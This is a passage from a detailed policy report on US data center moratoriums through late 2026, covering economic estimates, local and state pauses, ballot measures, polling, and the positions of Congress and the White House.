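It also isn't clear how long the boom would last without a moratorium. Gary Gensler, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, expects investment to pull back at some point, and told CNN that the only question was whether the recession would be soft or "something more dramatic". If he is right, a moratorium would bring forward some losses that were coming anyway. Bivens recommends that the government spend more and the Fed cut rates, as in any recession. That would also work after a moratorium,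 but a Congress too divided to lift the moratorium might struggle to agree on a stimulus.

None of the GDP estimates so far include AI's possible effect on productivity. Carollo and colleagues judge that effect small up to now, and Furman calls the signs "debatable and not large", but losing it could become the biggest cost of a pause. If AI raised productivity by 15 percent over ten years, the assumption behind Goldman's forecast of displaced workers, a one-year delay would leave output about 1.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been while those gains were arriving. That is more than twice the whole effect of the boom in Furman's model. A two-year moratorium that halved the pace of AI might cause a delay of about one year. But that delay would also give workers an extra year to adjust, which is why Sanders wants the moratorium.

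### The construction jobs

Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, up from the 212,000 it published around the beginning of June, Lichtenberg reported. The estimate is the gap between employment in certain kinds of construction and what Goldman would have expected, not a count of people on building sites, so it could include people working on other projects.

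If all 319,000 became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage point. US employers lay off five times as many people in a typical month. The losses would be much more serious in towns where a data center is the main project. They would also come at a bad time. Sen (2026) found in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market* that essentially all the net job growth in construction and manufacturing in 2026 was in four industries tied to data centers, utilities and related infrastructure. In November, when total employment fell by 6,000, specialist contractors for nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs.

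Data center construction jobs end when the building is finished, so a moratorium would remove months or years of work rather than permanent jobs. But an electrician who moves from one data center to the next may have steady work for as long as companies keep building, and a moratorium would interrupt that work.

In the short run, a moratorium looks likely to eliminate more jobs than it saves. Goldman put AI's net drag on employment at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. Even if a moratorium ended that drag completely, it would take 29 months to save as many jobs as the construction estimate puts at risk. Some of the drag would remain, because existing models would keep running and getting cheaper. The employment case for a moratorium therefore depends on AI displacing workers much faster in the future than it does now.

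## August 2025 to December 2026: moratoriums and ballot measures in towns and states

Many local governments have paused data center construction without waiting for Congress. In August 2025, four months before Sanders first called for a national moratorium, the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, halted new data centers for a year after residents objected to a large project near the city's wells. Several Indiana counties and some local governments in Georgia also adopted pauses that year. By August 2026, almost 40 local governments in Georgia had approved one, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). North Carolina followed, with moratoriums in 14 counties and 20 municipalities by early September 2026, up from 11 and 17 a month earlier, the trade blog TradesmenUp reported.

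### How a local moratorium works

A developer usually needs permission from a city or county to build a data center, and may first have to get farmland rezoned. Zoning codes list what owners can build in each district, but many don't mention data centers, so officials may have to judge a huge AI campus by warehouse rules that don't cover water use or the noise of cooling fans.

A moratorium gives officials time to write better rules. They stop accepting or approving applications, usually for 6 to 12 months, according to Moratorium Nation, an online inventory. A few local governments in Washington state used moratoriums against cryptocurrency mining in 2018, before the AI boom.

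The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends that moratoriums last at least 180 days to give residents time to take part. Coweta County, Georgia, chose a 180-day moratorium. Oklahoma City's runs until the end of 2026 or until the city updates its zoning code, and Huron County, Michigan, approved a three-year pause, according to Kiowa County Press's *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows*.

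Local moratoriums generally don't apply to existing data centers, and some exempt projects already under way. Tulsa, for example, let major projects in its pipeline go ahead, which the Sanders bill would not do.

When a moratorium expires, officials can extend it or replace it with permanent rules. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and then banned those above 12,500 square feet, which rules out any large AI site.

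Some moratoriums are easier to challenge legally, including county moratoriums in Texas, where counties have very little power over land use. Hill County approved a one-year moratorium in May 2026 after several developers approached it within weeks. County Commissioner Jim Holcomb said the county feared for its water supply and quality of life, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026).

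### Why the counts range from 54 to 632

Sanders's office put the number of local moratoriums at more than 100 in March 2026. Two months later, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cited a figure of more than 54 from Good Jobs First, a group that monitors business subsidies. The number was rising quickly, so the later figure should have been higher. Either it was out of date or the two counts included different things.

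Another tracker's total depends on which measures are counted. Deseret News (2026), citing the U.S. Data Center Moratorium Tracker, reported that 69 jurisdictions had active moratoriums in April 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* broke down the same tracker into 50 active moratoriums, four permanent bans, three proposals, and others that had expired or were at an earlier stage. The active moratoriums and permanent bans total 54, which may be a coincidence but suggests that Good Jobs First counted only measures that had passed. Sanders's figure could be right if it included proposed or expired pauses, or small townships that the trackers had missed.

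*Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) gives the largest recent count, 632 jurisdictions. The count comes from GatherGov, a company that searches the agendas and minutes of local government meetings. That method should find small places that other trackers miss, but it could also pick up votes that never became binding, so the number is probably best read as a high estimate.

Moratoriums did become more common. By late summer, Georgia and North Carolina together had more than 70, well above the national total that Good Jobs First reported in the spring. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Still, the United States has about 38,700 counties, municipalities and townships, so even 632 would be under 2 percent of them.

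### New York's statewide pause

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium. Its legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June 2026, 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Gov. Kathy Hochul, a Democrat who had said municipalities should decide the issue, didn't act on the bill. On 14 July she signed Executive Order 62, which created a narrower pause.

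New York's executive order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications for data centers that can draw 50 MW or more. The governor can withdraw the order without a vote. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), it affects only discretionary permits, where officials use their judgment. A developer that needs only routine approvals, such as coverage under an existing general permit, can still go ahead. The order does not affect local permits.

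The legislature's bill remained alive. According to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, it was making its way to Hochul's desk on 2 December. The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) differs from the order in these ways:

| | Executive order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 50 MW | 20 MW |
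| What stops | Discretionary state environmental permits for construction or expansion | All new approvals from the same department |
| Main exemptions | Applications complete before 14 July; manufacturing, research, education and medical sites | Sites already under construction; changes to existing permits; sites run by public research institutions |
| When it ends | When the state finishes an environmental study | One year after the bill becomes law |

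Hochul said the pause would last up to a year, but Davis Polk describes it as indefinite because the order ties it to the study. The bill's pause has a fixed end, and would run until December 2027 if she signed the bill in December 2026.

The bill's lower threshold would cover projects designed to avoid the order. Davis Polk suggests that developers consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 MW, but a 49 MW data center would still be more than twice the bill's limit. The order looks stricter on expansions, however. It covers them explicitly, while the bill lets the department modify permits it has already issued, which might allow owners to enlarge existing sites.

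The bill's permanent rules would probably matter more than its one-year halt:

- **Rates:** Utilities would put large data centers in a separate class of customers and charge that class the full cost of serving it.
- **Renewable power:** Data centers of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two thirds from 2035, and 90 percent from 2040.
- **Host communities:** Owners of new large data centers would pay for heat pumps, solar panels, water systems and similar projects in the towns where they build.
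- **Labor:** Builders of data centers of 5 MW or more would pay prevailing wages and use apprentices, and the iron and steel would have to be American.
- **Hearings:** A developer would have to hold a public hearing at least three months before receiving a permit.

The rate rules would also require regulators to work out how much of any increase in energy market prices was due to large data centers and charge them for that share. The share is difficult to calculate, as the competing estimates for PJM's capacity auctions show. Utilities would have until June 2030 to put the new rates into effect.

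The bill addresses much of what Sanders's conditions cover on power bills, the environment and labor, but it doesn't address AI safety, job displacement or sharing AI companies' wealth. Its timetable is also awkward, because the state's environmental report would be due after 18 months, six months after permits could resume.

Hochul's July order also asked state agencies to design a community investment fund and to consider making data centers pay for grid improvements in advance. In September she announced additional transparency, safety and incident reporting requirements for data center developers and operators, according to *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026).

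New York had four hyperscale data centers in operation and applications for 39 more, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. New York and New Jersey together had 657 MW of data centers running at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 MW in New York, about 18 times the two states' combined operating capacity. Many of those projects might never have gone ahead anyway, so the moratorium will probably have a modest effect on national compute.

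Mark McManus, president of a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, criticized the order, saying a moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs." Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch welcomed the order but wanted a moratorium closer in length to the three years his group had proposed.

### Maine, Texas and the other states

Maine came close to acting first. Its legislature passed a moratorium on data centers above 20 MW that would have lasted until November 2027, but Gov. Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on 24 April 2026. Mills supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. Her veto over a single project suggests how much opposition the Sanders bill could face, since it would stop hundreds of them.

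Texas has paused grid connections instead of environmental permits. On 3 August 2026 Gov. Greg Abbott, a Republican, directed the state's utility regulator and grid operator to audit every data center seeking a connection before approving any more. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that the state had 474 gigawatts of new power requests, about 90 percent of it for data centers. That is more than 20 times the combined capacity of the 96 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, so an audit could remove many speculative requests.

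Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) rightly distinguishes Abbott's directive from a ban. Abbott wanted to find out which projects were real, and the pause ends with the audit. TechSpot reported that the pause also exempts projects that bring their own power. A site that runs on its own gas turbines could therefore keep adding compute, though it might pollute the local air more than one on the grid.

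Lawmakers in other states have had less success. At least 11 legislatures had moratorium bills in early 2026, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures text that the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026) reposted. Vermont's moratorium would have lasted until July 2030. None of these states had imposed a pause before New York did in July, and Aton wrote in August that governors and legislators elsewhere were still hesitant to follow.

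Campaigners in Ohio tried to bypass the legislature by proposing a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 MW. They failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by 1 July, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), and now hope to put the amendment to voters in November 2027.

### The 2026 ballot measures

Opponents of data centers did much better in local votes. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and 40 went against data centers. So had all six measures from earlier in the year, bringing the total for 2026 to 46 of 47 (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

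These weren't all votes for a ban. In 13 of the November measures, a yes vote would have allowed or supported data centers, so opponents generally won those by voting no. Montminy sorted the year's 50 known measures, including three scheduled for December, into four groups:

- 24 bans and moratoriums, many of which applied to sites of 25 MW or more
- 10 advisory questions, which told officials what residents wanted but didn't bind them
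- 9 votes on a specific project, such as a rezoning or a bond
- 7 rules on approvals and zoning, such as a requirement to put large projects to a vote

The first vote of the year was in April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a Milwaukee suburb with a data center project that Trump had backed. Residents approved the measure by roughly 2 to 1 (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). MultiState reported that the measure requires voter approval for tax incentives, which makes future projects harder without banning them.

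Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, went further in June with a permanent ban. About 86 percent of the early count was in favor, according to *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reported that voters' main concerns in November included electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction.

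The 46 wins overstate national opposition because residents mostly chose where to hold the votes. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reports that citizen petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot. People are most likely to start a petition where a project has already angered them. But they still had to persuade a majority of local voters, and they did so in conservative places as well as liberal ones. Ohio, which Trump won in 2024, had 20 of the 38 measures.

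Two data center measures on December ballots differ widely in scope and duration. In Hollis, Maine, voters were to decide on 8 December whether to pause data centers of at least 2,500 square feet for 180 days. The town counts access roads and parking lots toward that area, which is about the size of a large house. A week later, Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote on a permanent ban on sites of 25 MW or more.

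Clarksville, Arkansas, had two referendums on 1 December over bonds of up to $50 billion and $5 billion for a data center project. Residents had forced the votes by gathering 425 signatures for each. McCauley noted that neither vote would directly decide whether the developer could build.

### Opposition to a data center nearby

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans surveyed in March 2026 opposed building AI data centers in their local area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. Only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant in the same survey, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

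Other pollsters have asked similar questions. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked about a site "in your local area" that would support AI. Draeger's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026) reported on an Economist/YouGov poll about a data center "in their community". In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), a quarter of respondents chose the option of neither supporting nor opposing one. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) covered a poll by Heatmap, a climate news outlet, that asked registered voters about a site near where they live.

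The exception is a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies. It found that slightly more people would support a data center near their home than oppose one (Axios, 2026). Particle.news' *Half of Voters Support a Temporary Moratorium on New Data‑Center Construction* gives the poll's sample.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | U.S. adults | 71% | About 25% |
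| Milltown, in Axios | May | 6,872 registered voters | 34% | 38% |
| Economist/YouGov, in Draeger | June | U.S. adults | 60% | 24% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 14% |
| Heatmap, in NationofChange | August | 2,045 registered voters | About 75% | – |
| University of Virginia | – | 3,200 adults | 65% | Under 20% |

Milltown's result is so far from the others that its question wording or answer options probably affected it. The other polls differ mainly in how they treat people without a firm view. Annenberg's 61 percent would be about 81 percent if the poll counted only people who took a side.

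Opposition has also risen quickly. In Heatmap's polling, which has used the same wording four times, 43 percent supported a nearby data center and 42 percent opposed it in August 2025. By February 2026, 51 percent opposed it. Annenberg measured a 12-point rise in opposition between its spring and summer surveys.

Over the same months, Annenberg found no significant change in what people thought of AI. Thirty-nine percent expected its effect on the country to be negative, and 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate it. People who used AI often were more hopeful about it but almost as likely as everyone else to oppose a local data center. These findings suggest that opposition has risen recently because of the data centers themselves rather than growing fear of AI.

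The reasons people gave Gallup in a follow-up survey fit that explanation. Half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, particularly water and energy. About a fifth were worried about local quality of life, and a similar share about costs such as utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself. Sanders has found a large audience for a halt on construction, but many of these people seem to want it for the environmental groups' reasons rather than his.

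### Support for a national pause

Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that in March 2025, 65 percent of voters supported building data centers in the United States and 14 percent opposed it. By April 2026, about 36 percent supported it and 53 percent opposed it. A month earlier, Gallup had found opposition to local sites 18 points higher than that, so roughly one American in six may object only to having a data center nearby.

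Support for a moratorium depends heavily on the alternatives a pollster offers. In the Milltown poll, 49 percent supported a temporary ban on construction and 16 percent opposed one. A Heatmap poll found majority support for a nationwide halt. In Oregon, two thirds of voters supported temporarily blocking new AI data centers (VanderHart, 2026).

The results were very different when Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters in July to choose between two policies. In *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 57 percent preferred "clear rules", which included community input and protection against higher bills. Another 23 percent preferred "a moratorium halting the construction of all new data centers". ARI presented the result as voters choosing guardrails over moratoriums.

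These results are compatible because someone who wants rules on power bills might accept a pause if it were the only option but prefer the rules if both were available. The 23 percent chose a moratorium over regulation, so the figure doesn't measure how many people would accept one. Many supporters of a pause also see it as a way to get rules, but ARI's question made them choose between the two.

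Opinion may also have changed since March, when the center-left think tank Third Way found little support for a national moratorium (Becker and Sagatelova 2026, *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?*). None of the questions describes the Sanders bill very closely. A "temporary ban" sounds milder than a halt with no end date that would also stop half-built projects, so support for the actual bill could well be lower than 49 percent.

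### What a town gives up by refusing

Fortune (2025) reported that supporters argue data centers bring growth and tax revenue to places that need both. Trump has accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty over "tremendous amounts of money", according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

Data centers can bring local governments substantial revenue. In 2024, Virginia's legislative audit commission found that they supplied from under 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in areas with established markets. A data center can pay a lot of property tax on its expensive servers while adding few children to the schools and few cars to the roads. How much a town receives depends on the tax breaks it offers, which nearly 75 percent of Oregon voters oppose.

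Jobs are a weaker argument for most towns. The same commission estimated that a typical data center needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction but only around 50 once it is running. Of the people who told Gallup they favored a local data center, 55 percent mentioned jobs and 13 percent mentioned tax revenue. In Virginia, however, the lasting benefits came mostly from tax revenue rather than jobs.

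A town in the PJM region that refuses a data center may lose the tax revenue and still pay the higher auction prices. But it keeps its land, water and quiet, which residents may value more than the money.

### Do developers move to the next county?

An industry source told S&P Global that broad moratoriums can cause developers to "shift projects to competing jurisdictions". When Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund welcomed New York's statewide pause, she said that separate rules in each municipality could similarly move projects from one to another.

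In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer continued with the project at the same site, outside the city limits in Pima County, but switched to a cooling design that needed much less water.

The clusters of moratoriums in North Carolina and Georgia could have formed because each county feared receiving the projects its neighbor had turned away, or because developers were looking for land in all those counties at once. Counts of moratoriums can't be used to tell which explanation is right because they cover laws, not projects. To find out how much construction a pause prevents, someone would have to follow each rejected project and see whether it was canceled, redesigned or built elsewhere.

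Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* concludes that local pauses won't slow the national momentum behind projects already under way. That seems right for now, since most moratoriums last a year or less and developers can still choose from thousands of other places. It would be less certain if states with much larger markets than New York's also adopted pauses.

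## June to December 2026: Congress, the White House and the midterm elections

States and towns can pause construction only within their own borders, so a national halt needs an act of Congress. In March 2026, few members wanted one. Rep. Maxwell Frost of Florida and Jayapal were among the first House Democrats to show interest, and Frost told E&E News that "this doesn't mean we're anti-innovation". PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the Sanders bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

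The idea of a moratorium gained a much more powerful supporter on 24 June, when Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey called for a national one. Pallone is the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles energy and much environmental policy. Ocasio-Cortez, who introduced the House bill the same day, told reporters she was "surprised and very encouraged" by Pallone's support.

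### Pallone's version of a moratorium

Pallone spoke at an energy subcommittee meeting to vote on eight bills, most of them meant to limit data centers' effect on the grid. He called them a useful first step but "not nearly enough", according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026). He cited electricity bills, grid reliability, diesel fumes, water, noise and light, and named four towns in his district that had sought moratoriums: Asbury Park, Red Bank, Old Bridge and Sayreville.

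Some of his figures need qualifying. He cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast that data centers may use over 15 percent of US electricity by 2030, but Cohen reported that this is the top of a range that starts at 9.5 percent. He also said that PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, had estimated that data centers cost ratepayers over $9 billion in a year. That figure came from the independent monitor and covered one PJM capacity auction. Pallone's district is in PJM's territory, where the evidence that data centers raise bills is strongest.

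Pallone wanted the moratorium to last until Congress could ensure that data centers "don't harm our nation's air, water, and power bills". Those conditions overlap with several in the Sanders bill, but Pallone didn't ask for government approval of AI products, protection against job losses or a public share of AI companies' wealth. Congress could meet his conditions with environmental and utility rules, and AI development could then continue at full speed. His moratorium is much closer to what the environmental groups asked for in December 2025 than to what Sanders described at Stanford.

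*Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reported that by late July, Pallone planned to pursue pollution rules, siting standards and ratepayer protections first if he became chair. If that failed, he said, "the possibility of a moratorium out there is certainly real." The Sanders bill would instead halt construction until Congress wrote the rules. Pallone compared his approach with New York's pause and said "we're kind of both saying the same thing", but under his plan developers could keep building while Congress debated the rules.

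It also affects how much pressure companies would feel. If Congress deadlocked, companies would be unable to build under the Sanders bill, but under Pallone's plan they would be free to build unless he could then pass a moratorium, which is harder to pass than most of the rules he wants. The strength of his threat therefore depends on how many votes a moratorium could get.

A committee chair has other ways to put pressure on companies. Pallone's staff had spent four months questioning Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about their energy use and plans. He said most had cooperated but SpaceXAI had not. He wrote to Musk demanding site visits and records for the two Colossus data centers in the Memphis area, where the company had run gas turbines before seeking air pollution permits.

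### The bill that nearly everyone in the House supported

The subcommittee went ahead with more modest measures. One would improve forecasts of how much electricity future data centers will need, and another would promote equipment that lets existing power lines carry more power. The most prominent, the Ratepayer Protection Act, came from Republican Rep. Gabe Evans of Colorado and Democratic Rep. Kathy Castor of Florida.

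The Ratepayer Protection Act would amend a 1978 utility law to create a federal standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the power plants and lines they need. Siegel and Portuondo (2026) explained in *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* that state regulators would have to consider the standard but could reject it. States unwilling to charge data centers more could therefore hold a review and change nothing, while the bill would add little in states that already planned to do so.

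That weakness helps explain who supported the bill. Google and Microsoft favored it, and the Data Center Coalition supported its approach. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Food & Water Watch urged lawmakers to vote against it. Allison Clements, a former member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), called the bill a useful expression of bipartisan support but expected it to have limited direct effect.

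The full committee approved the bill without opposition in July. On 16 September the House passed it 417 to 3, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Democrats Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, Delia Ramirez of Illinois, and Tlaib, who had supported the moratorium since January, voted against it.

It then failed in the Senate twice in two weeks. On 17 September, Republican Sen. Jon Husted of Ohio asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. Democratic Sen. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico objected. He said the bill did "nothing to meaningfully address" rising costs, and he had his own bill to make large power users finance the grid infrastructure they need. Democrats blocked Husted's bill again on 30 September, arguing that it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats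 block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

Election politics may have played a part. Husted was in a close race against Democratic former senator Sherrod Brown, who had attacked Husted's past support for data centers. Goddard (2026), in *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill*, quoted a Punchbowl News report that Democrats had to choose between blocking a popular bill and giving Husted a win on the race's "defining issue". Democrats denied that politics played any part.

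The bill failed in the Senate despite 417 votes in the House, the industry's support and a president ready to sign it, which shows how hard it is to pass any data center law. The senators who blocked it wanted it to do more, so its failure doesn't show that the Senate opposes stricter rules.

### Democratic leaders stop short of a moratorium

By the summer, some senior committee members supported a moratorium, but the Democratic leaders in Congress had not endorsed one. Rep. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the House Democratic leader, said in June that it was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment". Sen. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told union officials on 14 July that data centers must pay their fair share, but that his caucus had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" His audience may help explain the wording, because construction unions stood to lose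 work under a moratorium.

Castor, the senior Democrat on Pallone's energy subcommittee, disagreed with him. She said she understood the pressure on him from towns in New Jersey, "but I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'"

During the fall campaign, Jeffries still avoided saying whether he would push a moratorium as speaker, and his office declined to comment on his policy. NOTUS's *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming* reported that he said Americans wanted "some restraint" to keep their electricity and water bills from soaring. He also attacked two Republicans in competitive districts, David Valadao of California and Mike Lawler of New York, for voting to "unleash data centers". Valadao's Democratic opponent had endorsed a one-year pause in the district.

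Jeffries had reason to stay vague, because promising a vote would have pleased the activists but forced Democrats such as Castor to choose between them and the construction unions. Rep. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts still wanted a vote, to "at least give members the opportunity" to go on record. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch warned that a weak policy would bring Democrats "an immediate backlash from their base".

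### What the White House wants

The Trump administration has tried to speed up data center construction while promising that households won't pay for it. Like House Republicans, it has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state and local AI rules, but the Senate later removed the ban. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* argues that the ban would have stopped towns from limiting data centers. That is a broad reading, because the ban concerned rules on AI models and systems, while zoning codes regulate buildings.

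Trump's executive order of December 2025 had a similar goal, but a president can't repeal state laws. The order instead directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told White House advisers to propose a federal law that would override many of them. It required the proposal to leave state laws on data center infrastructure in place, apart from general changes to permitting.

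In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a single national standard on AI but left decisions about data center locations to state and local zoning. So the administration's campaign against state AI laws wasn't aimed at local data center moratoriums, even though Trump dislikes them.

Federal agencies worked to make data center construction easier. In the spring, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed reducing the federal requirements for public involvement and letting data center developers begin building before they had their permits. In July it declared that generators that don't sell power to the grid are exempt from the Clean Air Act's acid rain standards, which would help developers who run data centers on their own turbines.

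FERC moved toward regulation instead, ordering six regional grid operators in June to propose changes to how they connect very large users. Republican Sen. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota said the order gave Congress "a little bit of a breather" and that Congress was "probably not going to do anything" before the end of the session. Pallone thought FERC's action might have promise but would take months or years to produce results.

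### What the ratepayer pledge binds companies to

Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026, four days after Sanders spoke at Stanford. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on 4 March. By September more than 300 companies and other organizations had signed, including utilities and electric cooperatives.

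The companies made two main promises. They would "build, bring or buy" their own power supply for new AI data centers, as the Office of Sen. Jon Husted (2026) described it. According to a Senate resolution praising the pledge, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), they would also negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and pay for the plants and lines built for them whether or not they used the electricity.

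By paying whether or not they use the power, data center owners would protect other customers from the cost of equipment built for data centers that close early. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on equipment for a data center that closes after three years, when its owner has paid only $100 million of the cost. Ordinarily, other customers might have to cover much of the remaining $400 million. Under the promised terms, the owner would keep paying.

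The promise about power supply could also help if the power came from new plants. A company that contracted with an existing plant would add demand without adding supply, and the price could still rise for everyone else.

But the pledge is voluntary, isn't legally binding and has no penalty for breaking it. Pallone called it a "toothless" promise. A signatory takes on a legal duty only when it signs a contract with a utility or when state regulators approve a rate with those terms. Many such contracts are secret, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has kept its word.

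Republicans have proposed several ways to endorse or strengthen the pledge. Sens. Rick Scott of Florida and Roger Marshall of Kansas introduced the resolution praising it, according to Tampa Free Press' *Senators Aim To Keep Big Tech Off Your Electric Bill*, but the resolution would only express Congress's opinion. The Ratepayer Protection Act would write parts of the pledge into federal law, but states would only have to consider the standard. Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act would go much further, requiring even existing data centers to move off the grid within ten years, as E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers* reported.

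Trump supported the Ratepayer Protection Act in September and said he would have signed it. But during the fall campaign he urged the country to "let Data Reign" and described communities that refuse data centers as "backwards and poor". Ocasio-Cortez responded, "How about we put one in Mar-a-Lago?" Trump's remarks caused problems for Republican candidates in places where voters were angry about data centers, and some candidates distanced themselves from him.

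### Republicans who want limits

Hawley had warned in March that voters would punish a Congress that didn't protect them from higher bills, saying, "It'll probably be unpleasant." In June he argued that there "shouldn't be any more data center development" until the Ratepayer Protection Act became law. After the election he went further, becoming the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, according to *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026). He listed it among the things Senate Republicans should do in their last six weeks in the majority, along with suspending the gas tax and defunding Planned Parenthood.

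Hawley's moratorium would be much easier to end than Sanders's. His spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that it would last until Congress passed a "bill of rights" guaranteeing "no rate increases", which resembles one of the eight conditions in the Sanders bill. Hawley has other worries about AI, such as who is liable "when AI goes rogue", which he pressed experts about at a Senate hearing, but he hasn't made resolving them a condition for restarting construction.

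Other Republicans support local pauses or different remedies. Marshall said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because "people in Kansas are on fire", Newsweek reported. Sen. Katie Britt of Alabama wanted Congress to turn the ratepayer pledge into law (Everett, 2026, *Britt*). Democratic Sen. Raphael Warnock of Georgia called in August for a statewide moratorium, exempting projects that wouldn't raise bills, pollute or depend on secret deals.

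These positions don't yet add up to a coalition for a national halt. Matt Hasan, an economist who advises on AI, told Newsweek that people who want accountability from developers are "not the same" as those "prepared to halt construction nationally". He thinks the economic problem is real but calls a national moratorium a "blunt" and costly response.

Republicans who chair the relevant committees have been less interested. Rep. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Energy and Commerce chair, said through a spokesperson that a moratorium was "not the answer" and could slow American innovation in the competition with China. Sen. Mike Lee of Utah, who chairs the Senate energy committee, said in June that data center legislation wasn't currently a priority.

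### The November elections

On 3 November, Democrats won a large majority in the House and took control of the Senate. Data centers were a major issue in the campaign, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Many Democratic candidates had promised to pause or ban construction. Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned on restraining data centers, was elected governor of Texas.

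Sanders wrote afterward that most Americans want a moratorium and that there were "no more excuses, Democrats must deliver." The local ballot measures support his claim that data centers are unpopular. The congressional results are weaker evidence, because people were also voting on the economy, Trump and other issues. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Senate in Michigan, backed a moratorium and still lost. Whether a majority wants a national halt depends on how pollsters ask, since far fewer people choose one when strict rules are also an option.

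AI companies and investors had also tried to influence the elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both figures predate most of the campaign, so they don't show the industry's total spending. The two groups disagreed mainly about rules for AI models, and a candidate could take either side without supporting a halt to data center construction.

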